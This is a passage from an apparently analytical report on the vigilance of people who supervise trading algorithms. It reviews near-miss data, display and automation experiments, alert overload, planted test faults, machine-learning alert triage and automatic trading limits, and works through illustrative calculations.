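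Both coders had to judge attention from the written report alone. Leaver and Reader's example of an attention problem is a trade entered with its price and volume swapped. A distracted person might make that mistake, but so might someone concentrating on a confusing form.

Even a reliable percentage would not show how dangerous inattention is, because nobody recorded how often traders were inattentive when nothing went wrong. If p is the share of faulty trades that people made while inattentive, and q is the share of all trades that they made while inattentive, then inattention multiplies the risk of an error by:

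risk ratio = [p × (1 − q)] ÷ [q × (1 − p)]

If 28 per cent of errors occur while traders are inattentive, and traders are inattentive during 5 per cent of their trades, they are about seven times as likely to make an error on those trades as on the others. If they are inattentive during 28 per cent of their trades, inattention makes no difference to the likelihood of an error.

### What stopped the near misses

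*Near misses in financial trading* (Leaver, Griffiths and Reader, 2018) analyses 1,000 near misses at the firm, examining what caused each error and what stopped it. Leaver's doctoral thesis, *Human Factors in Financial Trading* (2017), mentions 1,042 incidents, which are the same 1,000 near misses plus 42 errors that were not stopped. Staff reported them between January 2014 and January 2016, which overlaps by a year with the period covered by the 750 incidents. Adding the totals would count many incidents twice.

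| | Helped cause the 750 incidents | Helped cause the 1,000 near misses | Helped stop the 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses | 61% | 52% | 0.2% |
| Situation awareness | 51% | 13% | 46% |
| Attention (part of situation awareness) | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Teamwork | 40% | 21% | 65% |
| People and computers | 23% | 21% | 15% |
| Leadership | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| Decision-making | 4% | 1% | 1% |

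The share of errors attributed to attention fell from 28 to 8 per cent. This may be partly because the 1,000 near misses exclude errors that got through, which more often involved poor situation awareness. But that can hardly explain the whole fall, because attention would then have had to contribute to only 8 per cent of the near misses among the 750 incidents and about 76 per cent of the errors that got through.

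A change in coding is a more likely explanation. The 2016 paper gives swapping price and volume as its example of poor attention, whereas Leaver's thesis attributes the same mistake to a slip, under typing errors and distraction. Typing errors also rose from 25 to 34 per cent of incidents. The difference between 28 and 8 per cent may therefore reflect how Leaver sorted the mistakes more than how well the traders concentrated.

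Of the 1,042 incidents in the thesis, 1,000 were near misses. Leaver selected reports partly because they described near misses, so the thesis also does not show that staff catch 96 per cent of errors.

Teamwork often meant that checking was somebody's job. Of the 646 near misses that teamwork helped stop, Leaver put 340 under "roles and responsibilities", which includes routine checks by the back office before it processes a trade. Attention helped stop 123 near misses, more than the 78 that lapses in attention helped cause. Computer detection helped stop 84.

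These checks work because several people handle a trade before it is final. A back-office check comes too late to stop an algorithm's order, but it may reveal an ongoing fault.

One case that Leaver used to train staff is closer to supervising software. During their morning checks, the staff who monitor traders' positions found a £93,000 discrepancy between the firm's database and their own independent calculation. The estimated value of a past deal had changed since the day before, which should not have happened. The system had crashed and reverted to old settings. Once staff entered the right settings, the apparent loss disappeared. They had caught a software fault by comparing two figures at a set time, without watching a screen for hours.

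### Errors that never reach the log

Staff can report an error only if they notice it. A supervisor who misses a fault that later corrects itself has nothing to report, so a log like FINANS is least informative about the lapses that matter most in supervision. Leaver and Reader also suspect that staff report typing errors more readily than poor decisions, which are harder to recognise and more likely to bring blame.

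The coding scheme has no heading for boredom, and Leaver and Reader did not examine stress or fatigue. The form recorded the date of each error and the date it was discovered, but dates cannot show whether people made more mistakes late in a shift.

Even the error rate is uncertain. The thesis puts the near misses at less than 1 per cent of trades, but 1,000 near misses in two years would be 1.3 per cent if the firm still made 37,500 trades a year. All the data also come from one firm. Leaver and Reader think its trading floor resembles those of banks and other trading companies, but accept that this needs testing.

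### Experiments with simulated trading algorithms

According to the University of Waterloo's *Finance* page, researchers there studied automated trading from July 2013 to December 2017, with Quantica Trading among their sponsors and partners. Li's Waterloo doctoral dissertation, *Exploring Automated Trading*, reports two experiments with a simulated trend-following system. Trend followers typically buy when prices have been rising and sell when they have been falling.

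Li compared moderate and high degrees of automation, meaning how much of the information gathering, deciding and acting the machine does. With moderate automation, participants had some freedom in how they traded. With high automation, an unfamiliar algorithm did the trading while they monitored it for faults. Of the experiments described so far, this comes closest to the job of an algorithm supervisor.

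Li also compared a conventional trading display with an "ecological" one, which is meant to show how the parts of a system affect one another so that people can recognise problems nobody foresaw. In *Ecological interface design for financial trading* (2017), from the same research group, the ecological display kept all the conventional panels and added a graphic linking the market, the portfolio and the trades. A supervisor might use such a graphic to see that a position was growing for no good reason.

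In Li's first experiment, with 24 participants, the ecological displays improved neither trading nor fault detection, and led to riskier trading decisions. With either display, there seemed to be a trade-off between workload and situation awareness, in which more automation usually gives people less work but a poorer grasp of what is going on. However, Li's participants traded under moderate automation and looked for faults under high automation, so the different tasks may have contributed to the result.

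In the second experiment, Li corrected flaws in the highly automated system, kept both displays unchanged and recruited another 24 people. This time the ecological display significantly improved fault detection. This suggests that a good display cannot make up for badly designed automation, although the two experiments used different people and both groups were small.

Li, Wang and Burns (2018), in *Improved Monitoring Performance of Financial Trading Algorithms Using a Graphical Display*, also found that a new display helped only under some conditions. People detected more algorithm failures with a display that combined conventional and specially designed graphics than with a conventional display, but only when the two kinds of graphics gave consistent information about what was happening.

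In the 2017 study, the ecological display made no difference to trading performance, but people held larger positions when they used it. They were also more likely to leave the portfolio unchanged when the system was making a profit than when it was in a neutral state. The researchers treated this as a moderately risk-seeking choice. If supervisors behave the same way, they may be slow to stop a faulty algorithm that happens to be making money.

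Nothing indicates that the participants in these experiments were working traders. Li's abstract does not give their occupation, and Li and colleagues describe their participants only as having a basic understanding of computer algorithms. The experiments also compared displays and degrees of automation rather than early and late parts of a watch, so they are better evidence about situation awareness than about the vigilance decrement.

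Experts may also respond differently to automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find the usual trade-offs.

### Where users of trading software look

Eye-tracking could help tell a lapse of vigilance from complacency by showing whether a supervisor who missed a frozen price feed had looked at it.

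Researchers have not yet used eye-tracking to measure how often inattention lies behind errors by traders who supervise algorithms. In *Usability and visual attention distribution with complex, dynamic computer systems*, Ognjanovic (2014) planned to have banking and finance students wear eye-tracking glasses while they used a trading simulator. She wanted to vary task difficulty and screen layout, and to test whether novices learned from watching a recording of where an expert looked. In a summary of the project, Ognjanovic and Hölscher gave as a reason for the research, not a result, that traders concentrate on information that seems relevant from past experience and ignore the rest.

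Ognjanovic, Hölscher and colleagues (2019), in *Display clutter and its effects on visual attention distribution*, later asked novices and experts to judge the riskiness of 28 pairs of stocks on cluttered and uncluttered displays. They measured how long and how often people's eyes rested on something, and what share of the possible moves between areas of the display their eyes made. A higher share generally suggests a less orderly search. Both clutter and expertise affected people's eye movements and judgements, but the participants were comparing stocks, not waiting for a fault.

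Professional traders may have only a limited advantage in finding things on a screen. In *Visual Attention and Memory in Professional Traders*, Bossi, Malizia and colleagues (2023) gave short tests, without eye-tracking, to 15 traders and 15 salespeople from a large banking group. They divided each person's average response time by the share of correct answers, so lower scores were better. The traders did better than the salespeople at finding a target among a few items, but no better at finding one among many or on a test of visual memory. Their advantage may therefore not extend to crowded trading screens.

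In *Multiviz* (Gokturk and Emiral, 2026), twelve people with a finance background completed six analytical tasks with an ordinary table and with a display of nested rectangles that highlighted important changes. They took about 242 seconds on average with the table and 113 with the rectangles, and they looked around the screen less with the rectangles. The display could help supervisors find a problem when they are already looking for one, but the study does not show whether they would notice one after three hours without a problem.

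### What a direct test would need

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of vigilance in traders who supervise algorithms. Researchers would need to watch these traders for whole shifts, with their usual coding, phone calls and alerts, and know exactly when each fault began. Planting faults in a live algorithm could lose money or disturb the market, so a realistic simulation would be safer.

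They would have to record false alarms and response times as well as missed faults, and ask supervisors at intervals how bored they were. They would also need to stagger shift starts, because otherwise the first hour of a shift might always coincide with the busy market opening.

Such a test would be large. Suppose supervisors detect 90 per cent of faults promptly in their first hour and 80 per cent in their fourth. For an 80 per cent chance of confirming the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the researchers need about this many faults in each of the two hours:

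7.84 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

With one planted fault an hour, 20 supervisors could supply enough data in ten shifts each, or somewhat more shifts if individuals differ a lot. But that is 160 times the rate in the earlier example of a desk, which assumed one serious fault every 20 working days. People detect a larger share of signals when signals are common, so the test would probably make supervisors look more vigilant than they are.

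At the realistic rate, 50 supervisors would need nearly three years to encounter a total of 200 faults in each hour of an eight-hour shift. Firms could learn something sooner from their own records by comparing how long past faults ran before somebody stopped them with how long that person had been on watch. Any one firm would have few such faults, but its supervisors would have faced them at their natural frequency.

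## What keeps supervisors attentive, and how well does it work?

Nobody appears to have tested whether any remedy makes traders who supervise algorithms more attentive. The evidence comes from laboratory volunteers, other occupations and single incidents. A remedy for one kind of lapse can also make another more likely.

### Shorter watches and better handovers

Mackworth's volunteers recovered fully after half an hour away from the clock, so two supervisors who take turns every half-hour should stay more alert than one who watches all morning. The gain would probably be smaller at a trading desk than in his laboratory, because many trading faults stay on the screen until somebody notices them. The firm would also have to pay two people to watch one desk.

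Very short watches leave supervisors little time to learn what is normal that day, which is the kind of knowledge Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get. If learning this takes a supervisor 15 minutes, it would take up half of a 30-minute watch.

Information can also get lost at every handover. An eight-hour day has 15 handovers with half-hour watches and three with two-hour watches. If supervisors leave out something important in one handover in 50, the chance of at least one omission in a day is 26 per cent with half-hour watches and 6 per cent with two-hour watches.

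In a structured handover, the departing supervisor works through a fixed list and the new one repeats the main points back. On a trading desk, the list might cover paused algorithms, altered thresholds, muted alerts and unreliable price feeds. The case for structured handovers is based mainly on handovers that went wrong. A list would probably have reminded the air traffic controllers to mention Flight 188's silence when they handed over. The desk that covered for Citigroup's usual monitors may have needed more than a list, because it was unfamiliar with suspensions of the bank's own orders.

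Citing the Citigroup fines, Linklaters advises that firms should arrange adequate monitoring cover for planned leave. Whoever covers also needs to know what each algorithm is supposed to do. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten principal trading firms, found that many kept detailed inventories listing each algorithm's purpose, owner and approved operators, though some firms' inventories left out the operators. With a good inventory, a night supervisor could sometimes tell whether an algorithm trading twice as often as usual was behaving as intended, without waking its developer.

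### A second watcher

Under EU and British rules, a trader and independent risk staff must both monitor each algorithm. If each misses 20 per cent of faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent of faults will go unnoticed by both. If half of each person's misses have a shared cause, such as a status light that stays green when a price feed freezes, that figure rises to about 11 per cent.

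The benefit of a second supervisor can disappear if each relaxes because the other is watching. If each person's miss rate rises to 45 per cent, the pair miss about 20 per cent (0.45 × 0.45), the same as one careful supervisor. These rates are invented, but the worry has some support from other occupations. The junior doctors Newton interviewed felt that alerts sent to a whole team were nobody's particular responsibility, and neither pilot of Flight 188 noticed that the other had stopped monitoring.

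ESMA explains that the head of a trading desk is not independent of its traders, and that an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge them. Independence in this legal sense should help when a trader is reluctant to stop a profitable algorithm, but it does little when the trader and the risk manager are looking at the same wrong number.

Colleagues helped stop about two-thirds of the near misses in Leaver's log, often because one person's job was to check another's work. A trading firm could copy this by giving a second watcher a different task from the trader's, such as comparing the algorithm's positions with the exchange's records every 15 minutes. The firm would also need to decide whether the trader or the second watcher responds first to an alert. The second watcher has to understand the algorithm well enough to disagree with the trader. The FCA found that compliance staff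 at some firms had too little technical knowledge to challenge trading behaviour effectively, and risk staff with the same gap would make poor second watchers.

### Pulling the plug without warning

A former chief technology officer of a major high-frequency trading firm told Borch and colleagues that he sometimes pulled the plug without warning his staff. He wanted to see whether they could react fast enough. He also wanted new staff to learn to handle a breakdown without punching their screens or yelling at their colleagues.

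This is the only drill with traders described in the fieldwork, and the account is one manager's recollection. Borch and colleagues give no reaction times and do not report whether staff did better in later drills or in real breakdowns. It is also unclear how many other firms do anything similar.

A sudden blackout is also easy to notice, so the drill tested how people respond to a fault rather than whether they spot one. If Knight had rehearsed a router fault, though, it might have found out beforehand that its technologists had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system. ESMA expects firms to have written procedures for cases such as repeated triggering of their order limits, and a drill would show whether staff can follow them under pressure.

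A surprise drill can cost a desk real money if it cuts off the screens while the desk holds a large position. Staff who have been through several drills may also mistake a real failure for another drill and wait for the manager to reconnect everything.

Simulations are a safer way to test supervisors. The FCA found that some firms frequently tested their algorithms in simulated markets, and that some quickly added each new period of market stress to the test data. A firm could put its supervisors in front of the same simulations, freeze a price feed without warning and time how long they take to notice, though the FCA's review describes the simulations only as tests of algorithms. Supervisors would know that they were in a simulation and would probably expect something to go wrong, so they might notice problems faster than they would during ordinary trading.

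### Planting test faults

Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so airports show them fake ones. In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if it were real, and then learns that it was a test. Screeners should expect threats more because they see them more often. The airport also gets a record of how many fake threats each screener catches.

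The laboratory evidence fits this reasoning, since volunteers missed a smaller share of signals when signals were common. But they also raised more false alarms, so test faults may make supervisors more likely to stop algorithms that are working properly.

Suppose a desk has one serious fault every 20 working days and its software plants one test fault a day. After 100 days, a supervisor who has caught 90 of the 100 test faults has a measured detection rate of 90 per cent, give or take about six points. Real faults alone would have given the firm only five cases. The test faults would also give it direct evidence about vigilance, which trading firms currently seem to lack.

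But about 95 per cent of the faults on that supervisor's screen would be tests. She may start to treat every odd price as a test, which is a form of the cry-wolf effect. To prevent this, the software should tell her that a fault was a test only after she has responded correctly, for example by using the kill function. The software would then have to block the kill command before it cancelled any real orders.

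A test fault must not hide a real one either. If the software shows a false frozen price on a supervisor's main display, she cannot see the true price until the test ends. An airport can hold a bag while the screener looks again, but trading continues during a test. Tests also cover only faults that somebody has thought of, so a supervisor could become excellent at spotting frozen feeds and still miss something like the reactivation of Knight's old program.

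### Giving the watcher something to do

Doing other work relieves boredom, but it does not always help people monitor. A second task improved monitoring in some laboratory studies but worsened it in the 1993 flight simulator experiment. The length of the task may matter, since the interruptions that helped in one early experiment lasted only 30 seconds.

A firm could set a timer to remind a supervisor to look up from writing code. The checking interval worked out earlier for a fault costing £1,000 a minute was about 3.1 minutes, so the timer would go off about 155 times in an eight-hour day. She would find nothing wrong nearly every time, and would probably soon learn to silence the timer without looking.

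Short tasks that concern the running algorithm seem more promising. A supervisor could write down the position she expects in 20 minutes and later compare it with the actual one, rather than log the current position, which Bainbridge thought people could do mindlessly. Working out a prediction requires her to think about what the algorithm is doing, which may protect her from the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed for slow takeovers. This is an inference from their experiments, and nobody seems to have tried such a task on traders. She could still avoid the thinking by copying her last prediction.

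### Fewer alerts and slower overrides

DeCoster recommends that a firm look up the five alerts it received most often in the past month and decide whether each needs an immediate response. He also suggests that managers ask staff why they ignore an alert, and that the firm replace any recurring vague warning with an alert for the specific problem behind it. These suggestions are sensible, but his company sells the technology and he offers no figures to show that they work.

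When faults are rare, most alerts will be false, so a firm that insisted that traders be able to trust every alert absolutely would miss many real faults. Plant engineers more realistically aim to limit and rank alarms, though ranking did little good at Milford Haven.

Reducing the number of alerts can also hide evidence of a problem. Linklaters advises firms not to over-filter the alerts that go to monitoring staff, after software used by one of Citigroup's teams removed 226 of 234. Grouping alerts is safer than filtering them, because a single message that one trader's orders had caused 284 suspensions in six seconds would have been hard to mistake for routine business.

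Compliance departments provide a more extreme example. A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes a broker at which one customer account set off nearly 13,000 alerts for possible manipulation in about 18 months. That is about 34 alerts every trading day. According to FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, the firm failed to investigate the account in time. Grouped by account, the alerts would have formed a single worsening case.

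Another approach is to make warnings harder to dismiss. ESMA recommends that traders should have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. This is meant to break the habit of clicking through warnings, but whether it works depends on what the trader has to enter. Typing 58 million into the wrong box a second time would not have helped the Citigroup trader. If the system had instead required the trader to enter the basket's expected value in dollars, it could have compared that figure, $58 million, with the $444 billion it had calculated.

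Traders can also get used to retyping orders. A trader who does it once a month will probably think about the order, but one who does it 30 times a day will find a way to do it without thinking. ESMA wants repeated soft blocks to alert monitoring staff, and expects firms to count how often their controls trigger. Those counts would reveal a badly set limit. To find out whether traders had stopped reading the warnings, a firm would also need to record how long they took over each one and whether the order turned out to be wrong. Cancelling an order or using the kill function should never require retyping, because delay costs money.

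### What regulators have found

For its 2025 review, the FCA read each firm's annual self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms. This is good evidence about procedures, but the published findings do not describe anyone observing supervisors at work. They also do not cover how long supervisors monitor without interruption, their breaks or the number of live alerts each trader receives.

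The FCA reported that "all firms had adequate pre-trade controls in place". These controls check orders before they reach the market, and many firms ran them on an internal server that blocked orders that broke a limit. However, some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls.

The FCA's clearest finding about workload concerns market-abuse alerts, which compliance staff investigate, rather than warnings on a trading desk. In some cases it found "a small number of staff being responsible for a significant volume of alerts". Where firms lacked formal procedures, alerts often took longer to investigate and close. The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. It also asked two of them for attestations, which are formal assurances that they would make the required progress, according to its reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Information on algorithmic trading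 controls* (2025). At the time of that reply, the FCA had made no further data requests.

More recently, the FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026), updated on 2 November 2026, lists algorithmic trading controls among the areas in its latest findings on banks. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the regulator had identified failures leading to "undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions". These problems do not necessarily involve an inattentive person, because a gap can arise when nobody connects a product to the monitoring system.

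In March 2026, the FCA fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank £338,000. The bank had introduced a new order system in June 2024, and over the next few months its automated surveillance failed to capture trades with an underlying value of about $3.05 billion, so analysts received no alerts from those trades. A daily comparison of the number of orders sent with the number that reached the surveillance system would probably have exposed the gap sooner than closer attention from analysts.

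### Who checks the alerts that software closes?

Firms with too many alerts and too few people may be tempted to use machine learning to sort them. The software learns from past cases which alerts tend to matter, then ranks new ones or closes those it scores as harmless. Good independent evidence on how well this works is scarce, and nobody appears to have published a count of how many alerts about real problems such software wrongly closes at trading firms.

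People can also sort alerts badly, so even imperfect software could be an improvement. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Imposes Record Penalty On Broker-Dealer* describes an American firm where, until late 2021, four employees with other duties reviewed more than 100 kinds of compliance report. They applied arbitrary filters to cut the number of alerts, and some important reports went unread for up to four years. In many cases the firm allegedly learned of customers' misconduct only when outsiders reported it.

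Suppose a firm receives 20,000 alerts a year, of which 200 are real. Its software closes 18,000, including ten real ones. Staff now see 2,000 alerts, and 9.5 per cent of them are real instead of 1 per cent. That is a large improvement, but somebody still has to find the ten. Some firms in the FCA's 2025 review checked random samples of closed alerts, which would work here as follows:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^k

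Here s is the share of closed alerts that staff sample, and k is the number wrongly closed. A sample of 500 has about a 25 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten wrongly closed alerts. Staff would have to check about 4,700 to raise that chance to 95 per cent, more than twice as many as the software left for them to review.

The person who checks the sample also has a vigilance problem, because only one closed alert in 1,800 is a mistake. After a few hundred correct closures, she may approve the rest with little more than a glance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice in using AI across financial services, including human oversight that is meaningful rather than box-ticking. Checking thousands of correctly closed alerts could easily become box-ticking.

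A firm could plant known cases here as well. If it adds 100 alerts about real past problems and the software closes five, the firm can roughly estimate how often the software closes alerts about real problems, without reading thousands of harmless ones. It can plant a few more among the closed alerts to test the person checking them. Neither test covers new kinds of problem. And if the software was trained on the decisions of tired analysts, it may close the same real cases that they used to dismiss.

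Sampling is more useful for surveillance than for live trading. A compliance analyst can reopen a wrongly closed case the next day, but by then a faulty algorithm may have been trading for hours. Software that sorts live alerts should therefore have a much higher threshold for closing them, and could move doubtful ones down the list instead.

### Should automatic limits carry the load?

One reason to rely on automatic limits is speed, because a fault that costs £1 million a minute does its damage before even an attentive supervisor can understand it. Limits also don't depend on a person staying alert. At Citigroup, automatic controls blocked about $255 billion of the mistaken $444 billion basket, or 57 per cent, before it reached the trading algorithm, and later suspended most of the rest. ESMA wants firms to build hard blocks into the algorithm where possible. Traders should not be able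 to get round them by splitting an order into smaller pieces, or override them with a colleague's consent, unless the firm has first reviewed the limits thoroughly.

The opposing argument is that limits catch only the faults somebody foresaw. One trader in Seyfert's study feared that a fully automatic system would miss the rare event that could ruin the firm. Faults may become harder to foresee as algorithms act on signals from machine learning, and ESMA expects firms to take that into account when they design their limits. By Bainbridge's reasoning, good limits also make the job worse for supervisors, because they leave them only the rarest and strangest faults.

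Limits on a failure's consequences weaken the first part of this objection. Nobody at Knight foresaw that Power Peg would start again, but software that enforced the $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up could have stopped the router without identifying the cause.

Such limits still need correct data. In the example of the frozen price feed, the market maker buys at £9.99 while its systems still value the shares at about £10. A loss limit that uses the same feed isn't triggered, because the trades appear to make a small profit. A limit on the number of shares would work, as would a loss limit with an independent source of prices. Similarly, DeCoster thinks alerts should come from outside the trading system because a faulty system may not detect its own fault. Limits also go out of date, like the one Citigroup loosened during the pandemic.

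An example puts figures on the objection about rarer faults. Suppose a desk has one fault every 20 working days, each fault costs £1,000 a minute until it is found, and the supervisor checks every 3.1 minutes. She finds a fault after 1.55 minutes on average, so the 20 faults in 400 days cost £31,000. If automatic limits stop 19 of them immediately and at no cost, she has one fault to find in about 19 months, and the firm is better off as long as she finds it in less than 31 minutes. If each automatic stop costs £500 in lost trading, she has about 21 minutes.

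Under the checking formula, she should now look about every 14 minutes, which gives her plenty of time between checks. But if she trusts the limits so much that she takes two hours to notice, that one fault costs £120,000, nearly four times as much as all 20 faults did before. A limit on total losses would cap the damage if the data it relied on were correct.

On these figures, limits are worth having even if they make supervisors somewhat less attentive, but not if supervisors stop watching altogether. The speed argument is strongest for faults that lose large sums within seconds, when a person is unlikely to help in time. People are more useful for handling slow or unfamiliar faults, and for deciding what to do with the shares after a limit has stopped the algorithm.
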